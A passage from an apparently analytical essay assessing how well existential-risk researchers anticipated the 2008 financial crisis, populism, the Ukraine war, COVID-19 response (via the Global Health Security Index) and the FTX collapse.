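That is some evidence against the idea that economists would have seen the future of AI very differently. If their forecasts centre on the same values as computer scientists' forecasts, adding economists to a group will do little to cancel its errors. But the agreement may partly reflect how the panel chose its members. An economist who joins a panel on AI has probably followed AI closely and read much of what computer scientists read. A labour economist or a historian of industry who had never thought about AI might bring a more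 independent view, though perhaps a less informed one.

The professions could agree and still all be wrong. The institute corrected its first report after a reader found a mistake in how it had presented one question. The question asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge events, not how probable the events were.

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) described the first repeat of a question from the opening wave, asked almost a year after the original. Repeated questions can show which professions change their minds as AI develops. To learn which professions best predict what governments and companies will do, researchers would have to ask the same people about those actions in advance.

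## The 2008 book "Global Catastrophic Risks" and the shocks that followed

Few of the tournament questions resolved so far concern politics or finance, but an older book allows another test. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008) collected specialists' accounts of the gravest dangers facing humanity and became the founding handbook of existential-risk studies. It went on sale on 3 July 2008, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. Ten weeks later the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and much of the world's banking system nearly failed with it. The contributors wrote without hindsight about the crisis or later events, so the book is good evidence of what the field was watching at the time.

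*Global Catastrophic Risks* deliberately covers more than extinction. It defines "global catastrophic risk" loosely but gives two reference points. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would be too small, while an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would count. The opening page lists economic collapse, worldwide tyranny, volcanic eruptions and scientific experiments that get out of control as candidates. A severe enough recession, which Bostrom had left out of existential risk in 2002, would therefore qualify as a global catastrophe.

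### Thirteen dangers and their authors

In a review for the journal *Risk Analysis*, Baum (2009) counted 25 authors and 22 chapters, of which 13 cover one danger each.

| Danger | Authors and their backgrounds |
|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | Michael Rampino, geologist |
| Comets and asteroids | William Napier, astronomer |
| Radiation from the Sun and exploding stars | Arnon Dar, physicist |
| Climate change | David Frame and Myles Allen, climate physicists |
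| Pandemics | Edwin Kilbourne, physician and virologist |
| Artificial intelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher |
| Particle accelerators | Frank Wilczek, physicist |
| Social collapse | Robin Hanson, economist |
| Nuclear war | Joseph Cirincione, nuclear-policy analyst |
| Nuclear terrorism | Gary Ackerman and William Potter, specialists in terrorism and nuclear proliferation |
| Biotechnology | Ali Nouri, molecular biologist, and Christopher Chyba, astrophysicist and former White House official |
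| Nanotechnology | Chris Phoenix, software engineer, and Mike Treder, writer |
| Totalitarianism | Bryan Caplan, economist |

The other chapters give background. A physicist describes the far future of the universe, and a biologist describes human evolution. James Hughes, a sociologist, covers end-of-the-world beliefs, while Yudkowsky covers common errors of judgement. A systems engineer and a former insurance director explain how their professions handle risk, and the American judge Richard Posner discusses public policy.

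Roughly ten of the 25 authors trained in the physical sciences, three in the life sciences and three in engineering or computing. Seven came from sociology, economics, law or security policy, and Bostrom is the only philosopher. The book's authorship does not fit Cremer and Kemp's picture of a field run by moral philosophers. It better fits the broader criticism about scientists and technologists, but more than a quarter of the authors had the kind of background that critics call missing.

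The choice of dangers is more open to criticism. The editors list twelve past events that killed more than 10 million people. Only three are diseases (the Black Death, the Spanish flu, and the smallpox and other infections that European colonists brought to the Americas), and the other nine are rebellions, wars, conquests, famines under particular governments, and murderous regimes. No volcano, asteroid or laboratory accident appears. Yet only four of the thirteen dangers in the table are mainly about how governments, armed groups and societies behave: nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, totalitarianism and social collapse.

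The editors reasonably answered that some new technologies may be dangerous in unprecedented ways, so past deaths are a poor guide to their risks. They also warned readers not to judge a risk's importance by its page count, and conceded in a footnote that large-scale conventional war would "surely deserve its own chapter" in a better balanced book.

### The economists and the judge

Posner, who applies economics to law, explained why governments spend too little on rare disasters. Politicians hold office for only a few years and have many other demands on their attention. Small countries wait for large ones to pay, and large countries are reluctant to reward them for waiting. As a rough check, Posner divided what a government spends each year by the damage the disaster would cause. A government that spends $1 million a year against a disaster that would cost $1 billion is acting as if the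 yearly chance were one in a thousand. If the real chance seems much higher, the government is probably spending too little. The editors pointed out that this check fails when $1 million already buys every useful precaution.

Hanson described how social collapse multiplies the harm of other disasters. People are careful on stairs, he wrote, mainly because one slip can lead to another until they break their neck. In a crisis, a judge whose life is at stake may accept a bribe. Thieves then expect to get away with more, and other people stop making investments that thieves might take. People may also stop trusting bank accounts and paper money, and then banks can no longer function.

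He also noted that the sizes of many disasters roughly follow a power law, in which the number of events larger than size s is proportional to s^−α. The larger α is, the faster events become rarer as they grow. If α is 2, events 100 times larger are 10,000 times rarer and together do a hundredth as much damage. If α is 0.5, they are only ten times rarer and together do ten times as much damage. Car accidents have a large α, so most road deaths come from many small crashes. Wars and plagues appear to have a small α, so most of the expected harm comes from the few largest. By this reasoning, the missing chapter on conventional war was a serious gap.

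Caplan wrote about totalitarian regimes, which try to control every part of life. He argued that Soviet and Chinese totalitarianism ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it, although they still could have. Those leaders had lost faith partly because they could see richer and freer countries abroad. With no such countries outside it, a totalitarian world government could last a very long time, especially if brain scans exposed secret sceptics within the ruling party or medicine kept the dictator alive.

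Bostrom and Caplan disagreed about this in correspondence. Bostrom thought a democratic world government might protect people from tyranny better than separate states do, and suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would make it very hard for one country to keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. He also warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government that later turned totalitarian. Thirteen years later, Cremer and Kemp made a similar objection to Bostrom's scenario of worldwide surveillance. The handbook of the supposedly techno-utopian approach therefore already included an economist's political criticism of it.

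### Finance, populism and the media in the book

The book has no chapter on the financial system, and its index has no entry for financial crisis, populism or democracy. The entry for "media" leads only to a discussion of anchoring, the tendency to keep estimates close to the first figure or image encountered.

Finance comes up mainly in the chapter on insurance by Peter Taylor, who took a doctorate in physical science and then spent 25 years in the London insurance business. Taylor reported a 2007 exercise in which the World Economic Forum asked business leaders, economists and academics to rate dangers over the next ten years. They gave two dangers a severity of more than $1 trillion: a collapse in asset prices, with a 10 to 20 percent chance, and a retreat from globalisation, with a 1 to 5 percent chance. In a 2005 survey by the insurer Swiss Re, executives of multinational companies did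 not rank a market crash among their top five worries, which were, in order, computer failures, foreign trade, corporate governance, problems with their facilities, and legal liability.

Taylor also warned that analysts who want to look objective tend to ignore the chance that their model is wrong, and so underestimate extreme losses. Many banks were making this mistake with their models of mortgage defaults. In his chapter on errors of judgement, Yudkowsky discussed the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 as a rare event that experts had underestimated. The book contained much of the reasoning that would later explain the crisis, but nobody had applied it to the banks of 2008.

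A shortage of economists does not explain this gap, since Hanson, Caplan and Posner all worked in economics or close to it. Missing expertise is an even weaker explanation for the absence of populism. According to Caplan's biography in the book, most of his research questioned the assumption that voters are rational, and he had recently finished a book on the subject. He believed that voters' mistakes do not cancel out, including a bias against foreigners and foreign trade. The editors had the right specialist for a chapter on what voters might do to democratic institutions, but his chapter was about dictatorships.

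Baum's review did not mention finance or populism either. Baum considered the book's most glaring omissions to be biodiversity among the dangers and structured methods for collecting expert opinion among the techniques. Baum particularly praised the chapters on AI and nanotechnology because those subjects lacked strong institutional support.

### The Oxford survey

From 17 to 20 July 2008, two weeks after the book came out, the Oxford institute held a conference on the same subject. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported an informal poll in which participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table shows the median answers.

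| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
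| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take these results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, which would make the medians too high if some participants left a box blank because they thought the chance was zero. They did not report how many people answered or what those people had studied.

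Still, the figures give some idea of how much risk the participants assigned to unlisted dangers. If the eight causes were independent, the medians would imply about a 16 percent chance of extinction. The figure for extinction from any cause was 19 percent, which leaves only three or four percentage points for everything else. This calculation is rough because medians of different people's estimates need not be consistent with one another, and nuclear wars are counted twice. New technologies account for about seven-tenths of the sum of the eight extinction figures.

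The poll suggests that the field misjudged some technology as well as politics. Participants rated molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that would build objects molecule by molecule, as likely as superintelligent AI to cause extinction, and more likely than AI to kill a million people. Eighteen years later, nobody has built such a system, while AI has advanced greatly. The forecasts run to 2100 and may yet come true, but so far the warning about nanotechnology looks like a false alarm, unlike the one about AI.

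Participants could also add dangers of their own. Several suggested a totalitarian world government, climate disasters or shortages of natural resources. Others mentioned genocide, attacks on societies that depend on fragile computer systems, and "bad crisis management". The last is about institutions, but the reported suggestions do not include a financial collapse or the decay of existing democracies.

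Methods other than polling were available. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, a chapter on how researchers estimate the chance of existential hazards, also covers simple mathematical models and fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that would have to combine to cause a disaster. A fault tree for nuclear war would have made participants consider which governments and safeguards had to fail, a step they could skip when giving a single percentage.

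### Three later shocks

"Global Catastrophic Risks" repeated a World Economic Forum estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of a collapse in asset prices within ten years, which was the field's clearest written statement on a financial crisis before it happened. The collapse came within about a year. That does not prove the estimate wrong, and the business leaders, economists and academics behind it had ranked the event near the top of their list. A few economists had been more specific. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned in 2005 that new financial products might make a catastrophic meltdown more likely. But most economists did not foresee the crisis, and a 2009 book by Posner criticised the profession for missing it.

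The populist turn of 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump, went against what Caplan had written in 2008. He thought it quite conceivable that Europe would be as unified as the United States within a century, and he believed a global culture had already begun to dilute national identities. Caplan was writing about centuries, so one referendum does not refute him, and he did expect nationalism to block a world government for the time being. If he was wrong, it was about the direction of the near future. Political scientists did somewhat better as a group. In 2004 Cas Mudde described a populist mood in Western Europe, and in early 2008 Larry Diamond wrote that democracy was in retreat in many countries. But few political scientists expected either of the 2016 results.

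Summarising Cirincione's chapter, the editors warned that relations between Russia and the United States might worsen until a crisis set off a nuclear war. In the foreword, the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that the threat of global nuclear catastrophe might only be "in temporary abeyance". These warnings hold up well after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although neither Cirincione nor Rees said where the crisis might start. The book's index has entries for Taiwan, Iran and North Korea but none for Ukraine. Participants in the Oxford survey were also almost certain that wars would kill at least a million people by 2100.

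International relations scholars had considered Ukraine specifically, with mixed success. John Mearsheimer gave the best-known warning in 1993, when he argued that Ukraine needed nuclear weapons to deter a Russian attack. He also made one of the best-known misjudgements in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, when he thought Vladimir Putin understood how costly it would be to try to subdue the whole country.

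### Whether such events belong in the book

By the editors' own reference points, only the financial crisis has a good claim to a chapter. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office reported estimates of lost American output ranging from several trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion, excluding losses elsewhere. The war in Ukraine has killed hundreds of thousands of people, far fewer than 10 million. In 2022 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that the war would cost the world economy $2.8 trillion by the end of 2023. The populist turn has no death toll or dollar cost to compare with those reference points.

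Defenders of the book can therefore reply that two of the three shocks were too small for it to cover. Hanson's chapter weakens that reply. If small disturbances can grow into collapse, weak banks and distrusted governments matter even when they kill nobody directly. The invasion also raised the chance of a nuclear war between the two countries that, by the editors' count, held about 96 percent of the world's warheads. A chapter on conventional war would have been the natural place to discuss that risk.

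### From the handbook to "The Precipice"

Ord's *The Precipice*, published twelve years later, was narrower because it covered only existential risks and was written by a single philosopher. Ord covered most of the dangers on the 2008 list in short sections and concentrated on nuclear weapons, climate change, engineered pandemics and AI. Nanotechnology, which had shared first place in the Oxford survey, became a minor topic. He did treat war between great powers as a risk factor, which partly filled a gap that *Global Catastrophic Risks* had acknowledged.

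Neither finance nor the decay of democracies received a chapter. Ord's narrower subject makes these omissions easier to defend. He also gave a one in thirty chance (about 3 percent) to human-made catastrophes that nobody has foreseen, which is close to what the 2008 survey had left over for unlisted causes. Including such an allowance is honest, but it gives no guidance about where to look.

### The turn to systemic risk

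More recently, researchers in the field have looked for danger in the connections between crises. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) combines the study of worst-case outcomes with research on how failures spread through connected systems. It begins by distinguishing complicated systems from complex ones. A jet engine is complicated, but an engineer can understand it by studying its parts. An economy is complex because its behaviour arises from how people and firms react to one another, and a small change in one place can have large effects elsewhere.

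Many of these effects come from feedback. Suppose that banks lose $1 trillion on bad loans and sell assets to raise cash. The sales push prices down and cause further losses, which lead to more sales. If each round of losses is a fraction g of the round before, then:

total loss = initial loss × (1 + g + g² + ...) = initial loss ÷ (1 − g), provided that g is less than 1

If g is 0.2, the total is $1.25 trillion. If g is 0.8, the same bad loans cost $5 trillion. If g reaches 1, the losses keep growing until something outside the loop, such as a government rescue, stops them. The hazard is the same in every case, and only the banks' vulnerability changes. Someone who estimated only the chance and size of the first loss would miss most of the danger.

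Arnscheidt and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to the whole world. They argue that almost every global catastrophic risk depends on how one global system of trade, politics, culture and infrastructure responds, with rare exceptions such as a physics disaster that destroyed everything at once. In their view, much of the danger arises inside that system. They draw on earlier work on "synchronous failure", according to which three trends make crises more likely to spread: the growing scale of human activity, closer connections, and less diversity. Pressure may build slowly and then break out suddenly, several stresses may strike together, or one failure may set off others. The 2008 crisis fits the last pattern especially well.

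This approach includes finance, elections and regional wars in the study of global catastrophe without requiring any of them to kill 10 million people. But Arnscheidt and colleagues offer a conceptual framework, not a complete causal model, and a framework that can fit nearly any crisis after the fact may not predict the next one. To show that it forecasts better than a list of hazards, its supporters would have to say in advance which connections are most likely to fail.

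Nine of the twelve authors work at the Cambridge centre, and a tenth works at a neighbouring Cambridge institute. The others are Nico Wunderling, a climate physicist in Germany, and Anders Sandberg, who ran the 2008 survey with Bostrom and now works in Stockholm. The Cambridge group includes the philosopher SJ Beard, the volcanologist Lara Mani, and Luke Kemp, whose background is in international relations. None of the twelve lists an economics department as an affiliation.

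Much of what they borrowed came from outside the field. One early definition of systemic risk they cite comes from a 2003 paper about bank regulation. The term "polycrisis", for crises that make each other worse, owes much of its recent popularity to the economic historian Adam Tooze. They also cite a 2014 book on globalisation and systemic risk by Ian Goldin and Mike Mariathasan. Goldin, an economist, was then director of the Oxford school that had provided most of the money for Bostrom's institute.

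## The COVID-19 pandemic: a foreseen hazard and misjudged institutions

Existential-risk researchers had expected a pandemic long before 2020. In the 2008 Oxford survey, the median participant gave a 60 percent chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people by 2100, and COVID-19 killed that many within about twelve years. Predicting how governments, laboratories and the public would respond to a pandemic is a separate task. The best record of what specialists expected of that response is the Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries by their readiness for epidemics. It came out in October 2019, about two months before China reported the first cases.

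### Warnings before 2020

In a blog post of 11 March 2015, Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity, in which it included natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons, as its top priority among global catastrophic risks. It thought that only AI, among the risks on its list, might be more likely to cause a massive global disruption. Governments already spent heavily on preparedness, but private donors spent little, so the foundation thought its own funding could be useful. In January 2017 it recommended a $16 million grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, its largest biosecurity grant at the time (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

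*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) considered which disasters were most likely in the next five years. According to ScienceAlert, it ranked pandemics and nuclear war first, ahead of climate change and AI. COVID-19 arrived within the five years, but the report was about much larger disasters. Gizmodo gives its threshold as the death of 10 percent of humanity, or nearly 800 million people, and COVID-19 killed well under 1 percent. The ranking looks good in hindsight, but one smaller pandemic cannot show whether the report's probability for the larger kind was right.

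The field worried most about engineered diseases. Zabel (2017), in *Biosecurity as an EA cause area*, explained that Open Philanthropy considered deliberate attacks the most likely source of a global biological catastrophe, ahead of natural outbreaks and accidents. People still dispute where COVID-19 came from, but there is no good evidence that it was an attack. The field's warnings of a pandemic still proved correct. Virologists and the World Health Organization (WHO) had also warned of one for decades, but few other private funders had ranked the danger so high.

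### How the index scored countries

The Johns Hopkins centre made the index with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the Economist Intelligence Unit did the research. Open Philanthropy, the Gates Foundation and the Robertson Foundation paid for it. The project took two and a half years, and 21 experts from 13 countries reviewed the work (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics*, 2019).

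Researchers answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries, using only public information. They then scored each country out of 100 in six categories based on the answers: outbreak prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers politics, social conditions and infrastructure. The overall score was a weighted average of the six.

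The United States came first with a score of 83.5, while the average country scored about 40. President Trump held up a chart of the ranking at a press conference on 26 February 2020. The index's makers had correctly stressed that no country was fully prepared. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, written during the first months of the pandemic, they pointed out that the United States had scored zero for public confidence in government and ranked 175th for access to healthcare. It ranked only 59th on political risk and socio-economic resilience.

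An average can hide weaknesses like these. Suppose a country scores 90 in five equally weighted categories and 30 in the sixth. Its average is 80, higher than that of a country that scores 75 in all six. If an effective response depends on all six working together, the second country may well cope better.

### Comparing scores with deaths

In early comparisons, countries that scored higher on the index tended to have more deaths, not fewer. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, a study of deaths up to July 2020, found a weak correlation of 0.31 between preparedness scores and deaths per million. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a stronger correlation of 0.52 early in the pandemic among the larger European Union countries plus Britain. That correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries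 with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths.

Part of the puzzle came from how countries count deaths and how old their people are. The table shows two imaginary countries of 10 million people that each lose 15,000 people to the pandemic. In a reference country, the disease kills 1 percent of people over 65 and 0.05 percent of everyone else.

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
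| People over 65 | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| Deaths expected at the reference rates | 24,000 | 9,750 |
| Actual deaths | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Actual deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.63 | 1.54 |
| Deaths the government reports | 15,000 | 1,500 |

The two countries have equal death rates, but official figures make the younger one look ten times safer. Once age is taken into account, the younger country did much worse. One study in Zambia found undercounting on this scale, with actual COVID-19 deaths about ten times the reported number. Poorer countries tend to have younger populations, weaker death registration and lower scores on the index, so crude comparisons favour them.

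Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) corrected for both problems in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They divided each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, by the deaths expected for its age structure at American rates. Across 183 countries, the correlation between index scores and excess death rates was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. When they also adjusted for national income, each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, where the world average ratio was 1.79.

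This is the expected relation, but it depends on whose estimates of excess deaths are right. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, and the relation disappeared when they switched to estimates by the WHO or *The Economist*. For countries with low scores, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's, and many of these countries have no reliable death records to check them against. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two sources rely too much on official counts. That is plausible, but several of them had worked on the index, including Jennifer Nuzzo, one of its leaders.

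*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used the same institute's data and reached a less favourable result. After adjusting for income, age, altitude, body weight and other conditions, it found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted the government and one another, and where there was less corruption. If these links were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people might have cut global infections by about 40 percent, and doing the same for trust in government might have cut them by about 13 percent. The links may not be causal, because trusting countries differ from others in many ways that a statistical model may miss.

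Two more recent studies support different readings of the index. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson summarised their December 2025 paper, which analysed islands separately. Among non-island countries, one that would otherwise have had 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer with a score ten points higher, even after adjusting for income and corruption. Among islands the score made no difference. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared 59 countries with complete monthly death records. High scores went with fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when they looked at rich and emerging economies separately. They concluded that the index mostly measures a country's general strength and poorly predicts which of two similar countries will do better.

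The risk environment category, the one closest to politics, gave the most consistent results. It had the strongest association with deaths in Boyd and colleagues' study, and was one of only two categories that mattered in Jang and colleagues' model. In Ledesma and colleagues' work, it was the only category that stayed linked to fewer deaths whichever estimates they used. The United States ranked 41st of 57 high-income countries on their measure of deaths, and 30th on risk environment. The index therefore contained the political information that mattered, but gave it too little weight in the overall score.

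### Tests, borders and trust

The index gave the United States high marks for laboratories and disease surveillance. But in February 2020, the first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty, and federal rules kept other laboratories from quickly using their own. These institutional failures delayed testing even though the country had the equipment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative later acknowledged that the index had not considered testing and reporting by individual states.

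Institutions more clearly misjudged border closures. The 2019 index took marks away from countries that had recently banned travellers because of an outbreak and lacked international support for the ban, in keeping with the usual view among health officials that such bans do more harm than good. During COVID-19, island countries that closed their borders early, such as New Zealand, had very few deaths. Boyd and colleagues found an average of 59 excess deaths per 100,000 on islands and 193 elsewhere, and now want preparedness scores to include border controls. In 2017, Boyd, Baker, Wilson and others had already published a model in which closing New Zealand's borders was worth the cost in a severe enough pandemic.

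Dated forecasts of the politics are harder to find. The best known is Event 201, an exercise that the Johns Hopkins centre held in October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a Pandemic Exercise, Include Global Business Leaders* lists Open Philanthropy as the funder. Fifteen leaders from government, business and public health advised the world on a fictional coronavirus. According to Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts*, they discussed medical supplies, trade and travel, the economic fallout, and communication with the public. Lockdowns were not a separate topic. In January 2020 the centre said the exercise was not a prediction but had highlighted problems likely to arise in a real pandemic.

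The same centre had come closer to the later quarrels over vaccines in a 2017 scenario about another fictional coronavirus, in which rumours spread on social media and many people refuse a new vaccine. One of the writers, Monica Schoch-Spana, is a medical anthropologist. The psychologist Steven Taylor also warned of vaccine refusal in a late 2019 book on the psychology of pandemics. The political scientists Robert Blair, Benjamin Morse and Lily Tsai surveyed people in Liberia's capital during the Ebola epidemic and reported in 2017 that residents who distrusted the government were less likely to obey rules on social distancing.

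Social scientists had therefore identified the mechanism before 2020. But these three works were chosen with hindsight, and none predicted which countries would do badly. There seems to be no 2019 ranking by political scientists to compare with the index, so nobody can say whether they would have ranked the United States lower.

### Who misjudged the response

Specialists in epidemics, not philosophers, made the index. The Chinese edition of its report, Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues' *全球卫生安全保障指数* (2019), lists its authors' posts and degrees. Elizabeth Cameron ran biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Nuzzo had a doctorate in public health, and several contributors had master's degrees in it. The 2016 report that ranked pandemics so high came from two Oxford groups, and its lead author had trained as a mathematician. In this case, outsiders judged the hazard well, while specialists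 overrated the country with the most laboratories and plans.

That is a problem for any explanation that blames philosophers and technologists. A weaker version could still hold, since public health is not political science either, and a political scientist might have given more weight to mistrust and divided government. But the index covered government effectiveness and public confidence, and its launch included a warning that political will was needed. If the index was wrong, the error was in how much weight it gave these factors.

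Shared funding is another possible cause, because Open Philanthropy supported the index, the exercise and the centre behind both. The WHO's assessment tool, the Joint External Evaluation, is evidence against this, because its scores correlated at 0.82 with the index's and predicted early deaths no better than the index did. Health-security specialists in general seem to have measured what countries had, such as laboratories, plans and trained staff, with little idea of how leaders would use it.

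The index's makers reply that it was never a forecast. Rose, Paterra and colleagues, in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, compare it to a check of a building's fire alarms, which cannot show whether people will leave when the alarm rings. That fairly describes what an inventory can do, but it is less convincing as a defence of publishing a ranking, because readers naturally take first place to mean that a country will do well. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, still found that progress on the index helped health systems withstand the pandemic, as measured by childhood vaccination rates.

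### What changed afterwards

Rose and colleagues, who belonged to the index's own team, also recommended adding more political and social measures, after finding fewer deaths in countries with more social cohesion, less polarisation and less corruption. The 2021 edition scores trust in medical advice as well as confidence in government. The United States came first again, but ranked 31st on risk environment, according to Devex's *2021 GHS Index finds world dangerously unprepared for future pandemics*. Adding trust to a score doesn't guarantee a better prediction, since in Ledesma and colleagues' analysis, confidence in government was still associated with fewer deaths after adjustment for income, but trust in medical advice was not. According to Boyd and colleagues, the WHO's tool still has no category for the risk environment.

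Existential-risk researchers have since given institutions more attention. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on which places could best withstand global catastrophes. The factors they list as protective in pandemics include decisive leadership, trust, low corruption, low inequality and democracy, as well as hospitals and laboratories. They also warn that societies tend to become more authoritarian during crises, which may weaken them. They call the index too light on governance and leadership but a generally good predictor of excess deaths. Boyd co-wrote the review, and its verdict on the index rests partly on his own research. Jang and colleagues' more sceptical study came out only three weeks before the review.

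The funders drew a somewhat different lesson. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wrote that the pandemic had strengthened its resolve to prevent anything worse. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports more than $260 million in grants and an emphasis on risks from advanced technology. The fund's managing director, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, co-wrote the 2016 report. Governments have been harder to persuade. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation and a former White House official, said in *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors, that policymakers had "pandemic fatigue" and were tired of paying for preparedness.

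## FTX in 2022 and OpenAI's board in 2023

The Global Health Security Index recorded which countries had laboratories and plans, but not how leaders would use them. Two later failures happened much closer to existential-risk studies. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charity had become one of the field's largest funders, collapsed in a fraud. A year later OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive and lost control of the company within five days. Money, law and power inside organisations were central to both cases, and people in or near the field had access and information that outsiders lacked.

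### A funder from inside the movement

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met Will MacAskill in 2013. MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". In 2017 Bankman-Fried started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to donate half the profits. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, Alameda's first funding came from two donors in the movement. One was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the existential-risk centre at Cambridge, who lent it $110 million in cryptocurrency.

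Bankman-Fried opened FTX in 2019. In early 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced that it would give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its focus areas included AI safety, catastrophic biological risks and better institutions. In less than nine months it gave more than $160 million, about $33 million of it to organisations connected to MacAskill, who also advised the fund.

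Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at the Oxford institute, ran the fund with a few colleagues. One had studied economics and another had a law degree, so the team was not made up entirely of philosophers and technologists.

### The collapse

FTX held its customers' money while they traded, and secretly let Alameda, which Bankman-Fried also owned, spend it. Much of Alameda's apparent wealth consisted of tokens that FTX had created, as the news site CoinDesk reported on 2 November 2022. A rival exchange, Binance, then said it would sell its holding of them. The tokens' price fell, and customers rushed to withdraw their money.

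A simplified example shows why the arrangement was so fragile. Suppose an exchange owes its customers $10 billion. It has $4 billion in cash and has lent the other $6 billion to a sister firm, with the exchange's own tokens as security. On an ordinary day few people withdraw money, and nobody notices the shortfall. If customers lose confidence and all withdraw, the cash covers the first 40 percent of their deposits and the exchange has to sell the tokens to pay the rest. But nobody wants the tokens of a failing exchange, so the security is worthless when the exchange needs it.

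FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. *Sadly, FTX*, a timeline published soon afterwards, lists an $8 billion accounting entry for a hidden, poorly labelled account, and a back door that let Bankman-Fried move funds without anyone else knowing. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and charities lost grants they had been promised. The lawyer who took over FTX had handled Enron's bankruptcy, and he wrote in a court filing that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls" (quoted in Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018*). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

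### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

People inside the movement had worried about Bankman-Fried for years. In April 2018 four Alameda managers, including Mac Aulay, met with him and asked him to resign. A planning document for the meeting accused him of "misreporting numbers" and of ignoring calls for better accounting. A software engineer who worked there told TIME that the firm did not know how much money it had. Bankman-Fried refused, and the four managers left with about half of the 30 employees.

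According to TIME's sources, Mac Aulay and others then warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, a co-head of Open Philanthropy, but some of the movement's leaders played the complaints down as typical start-up quarrels or one person's word against another's. Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, but his standing recovered as his wealth grew. In 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce him to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

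The warnings were about dishonesty, poor controls and relationships with subordinates. None of the people who gave them told TIME that they had reported a specific crime or foreseen a fraud on this scale. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a former Alameda employee pointed out that those who left in 2018 could not have had first-hand knowledge of FTX, which did not exist yet. Effective Ventures, the movement's main umbrella charity, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate and later said that Mintz had found no evidence that the charity's staff or trustees knew of the fraud. MacAskill wrote in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) that Mintz had strongly opposed his speaking publicly during the inquiry because it might influence other witnesses.

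So the leaders did not know about the crime, but traders and programmers who had worked with Bankman-Fried had given them good reason to distrust him and his accounting. A degree in economics would have added little, although someone with experience running a company might have taken the complaints about accounting more seriously.

### Cowen's argument

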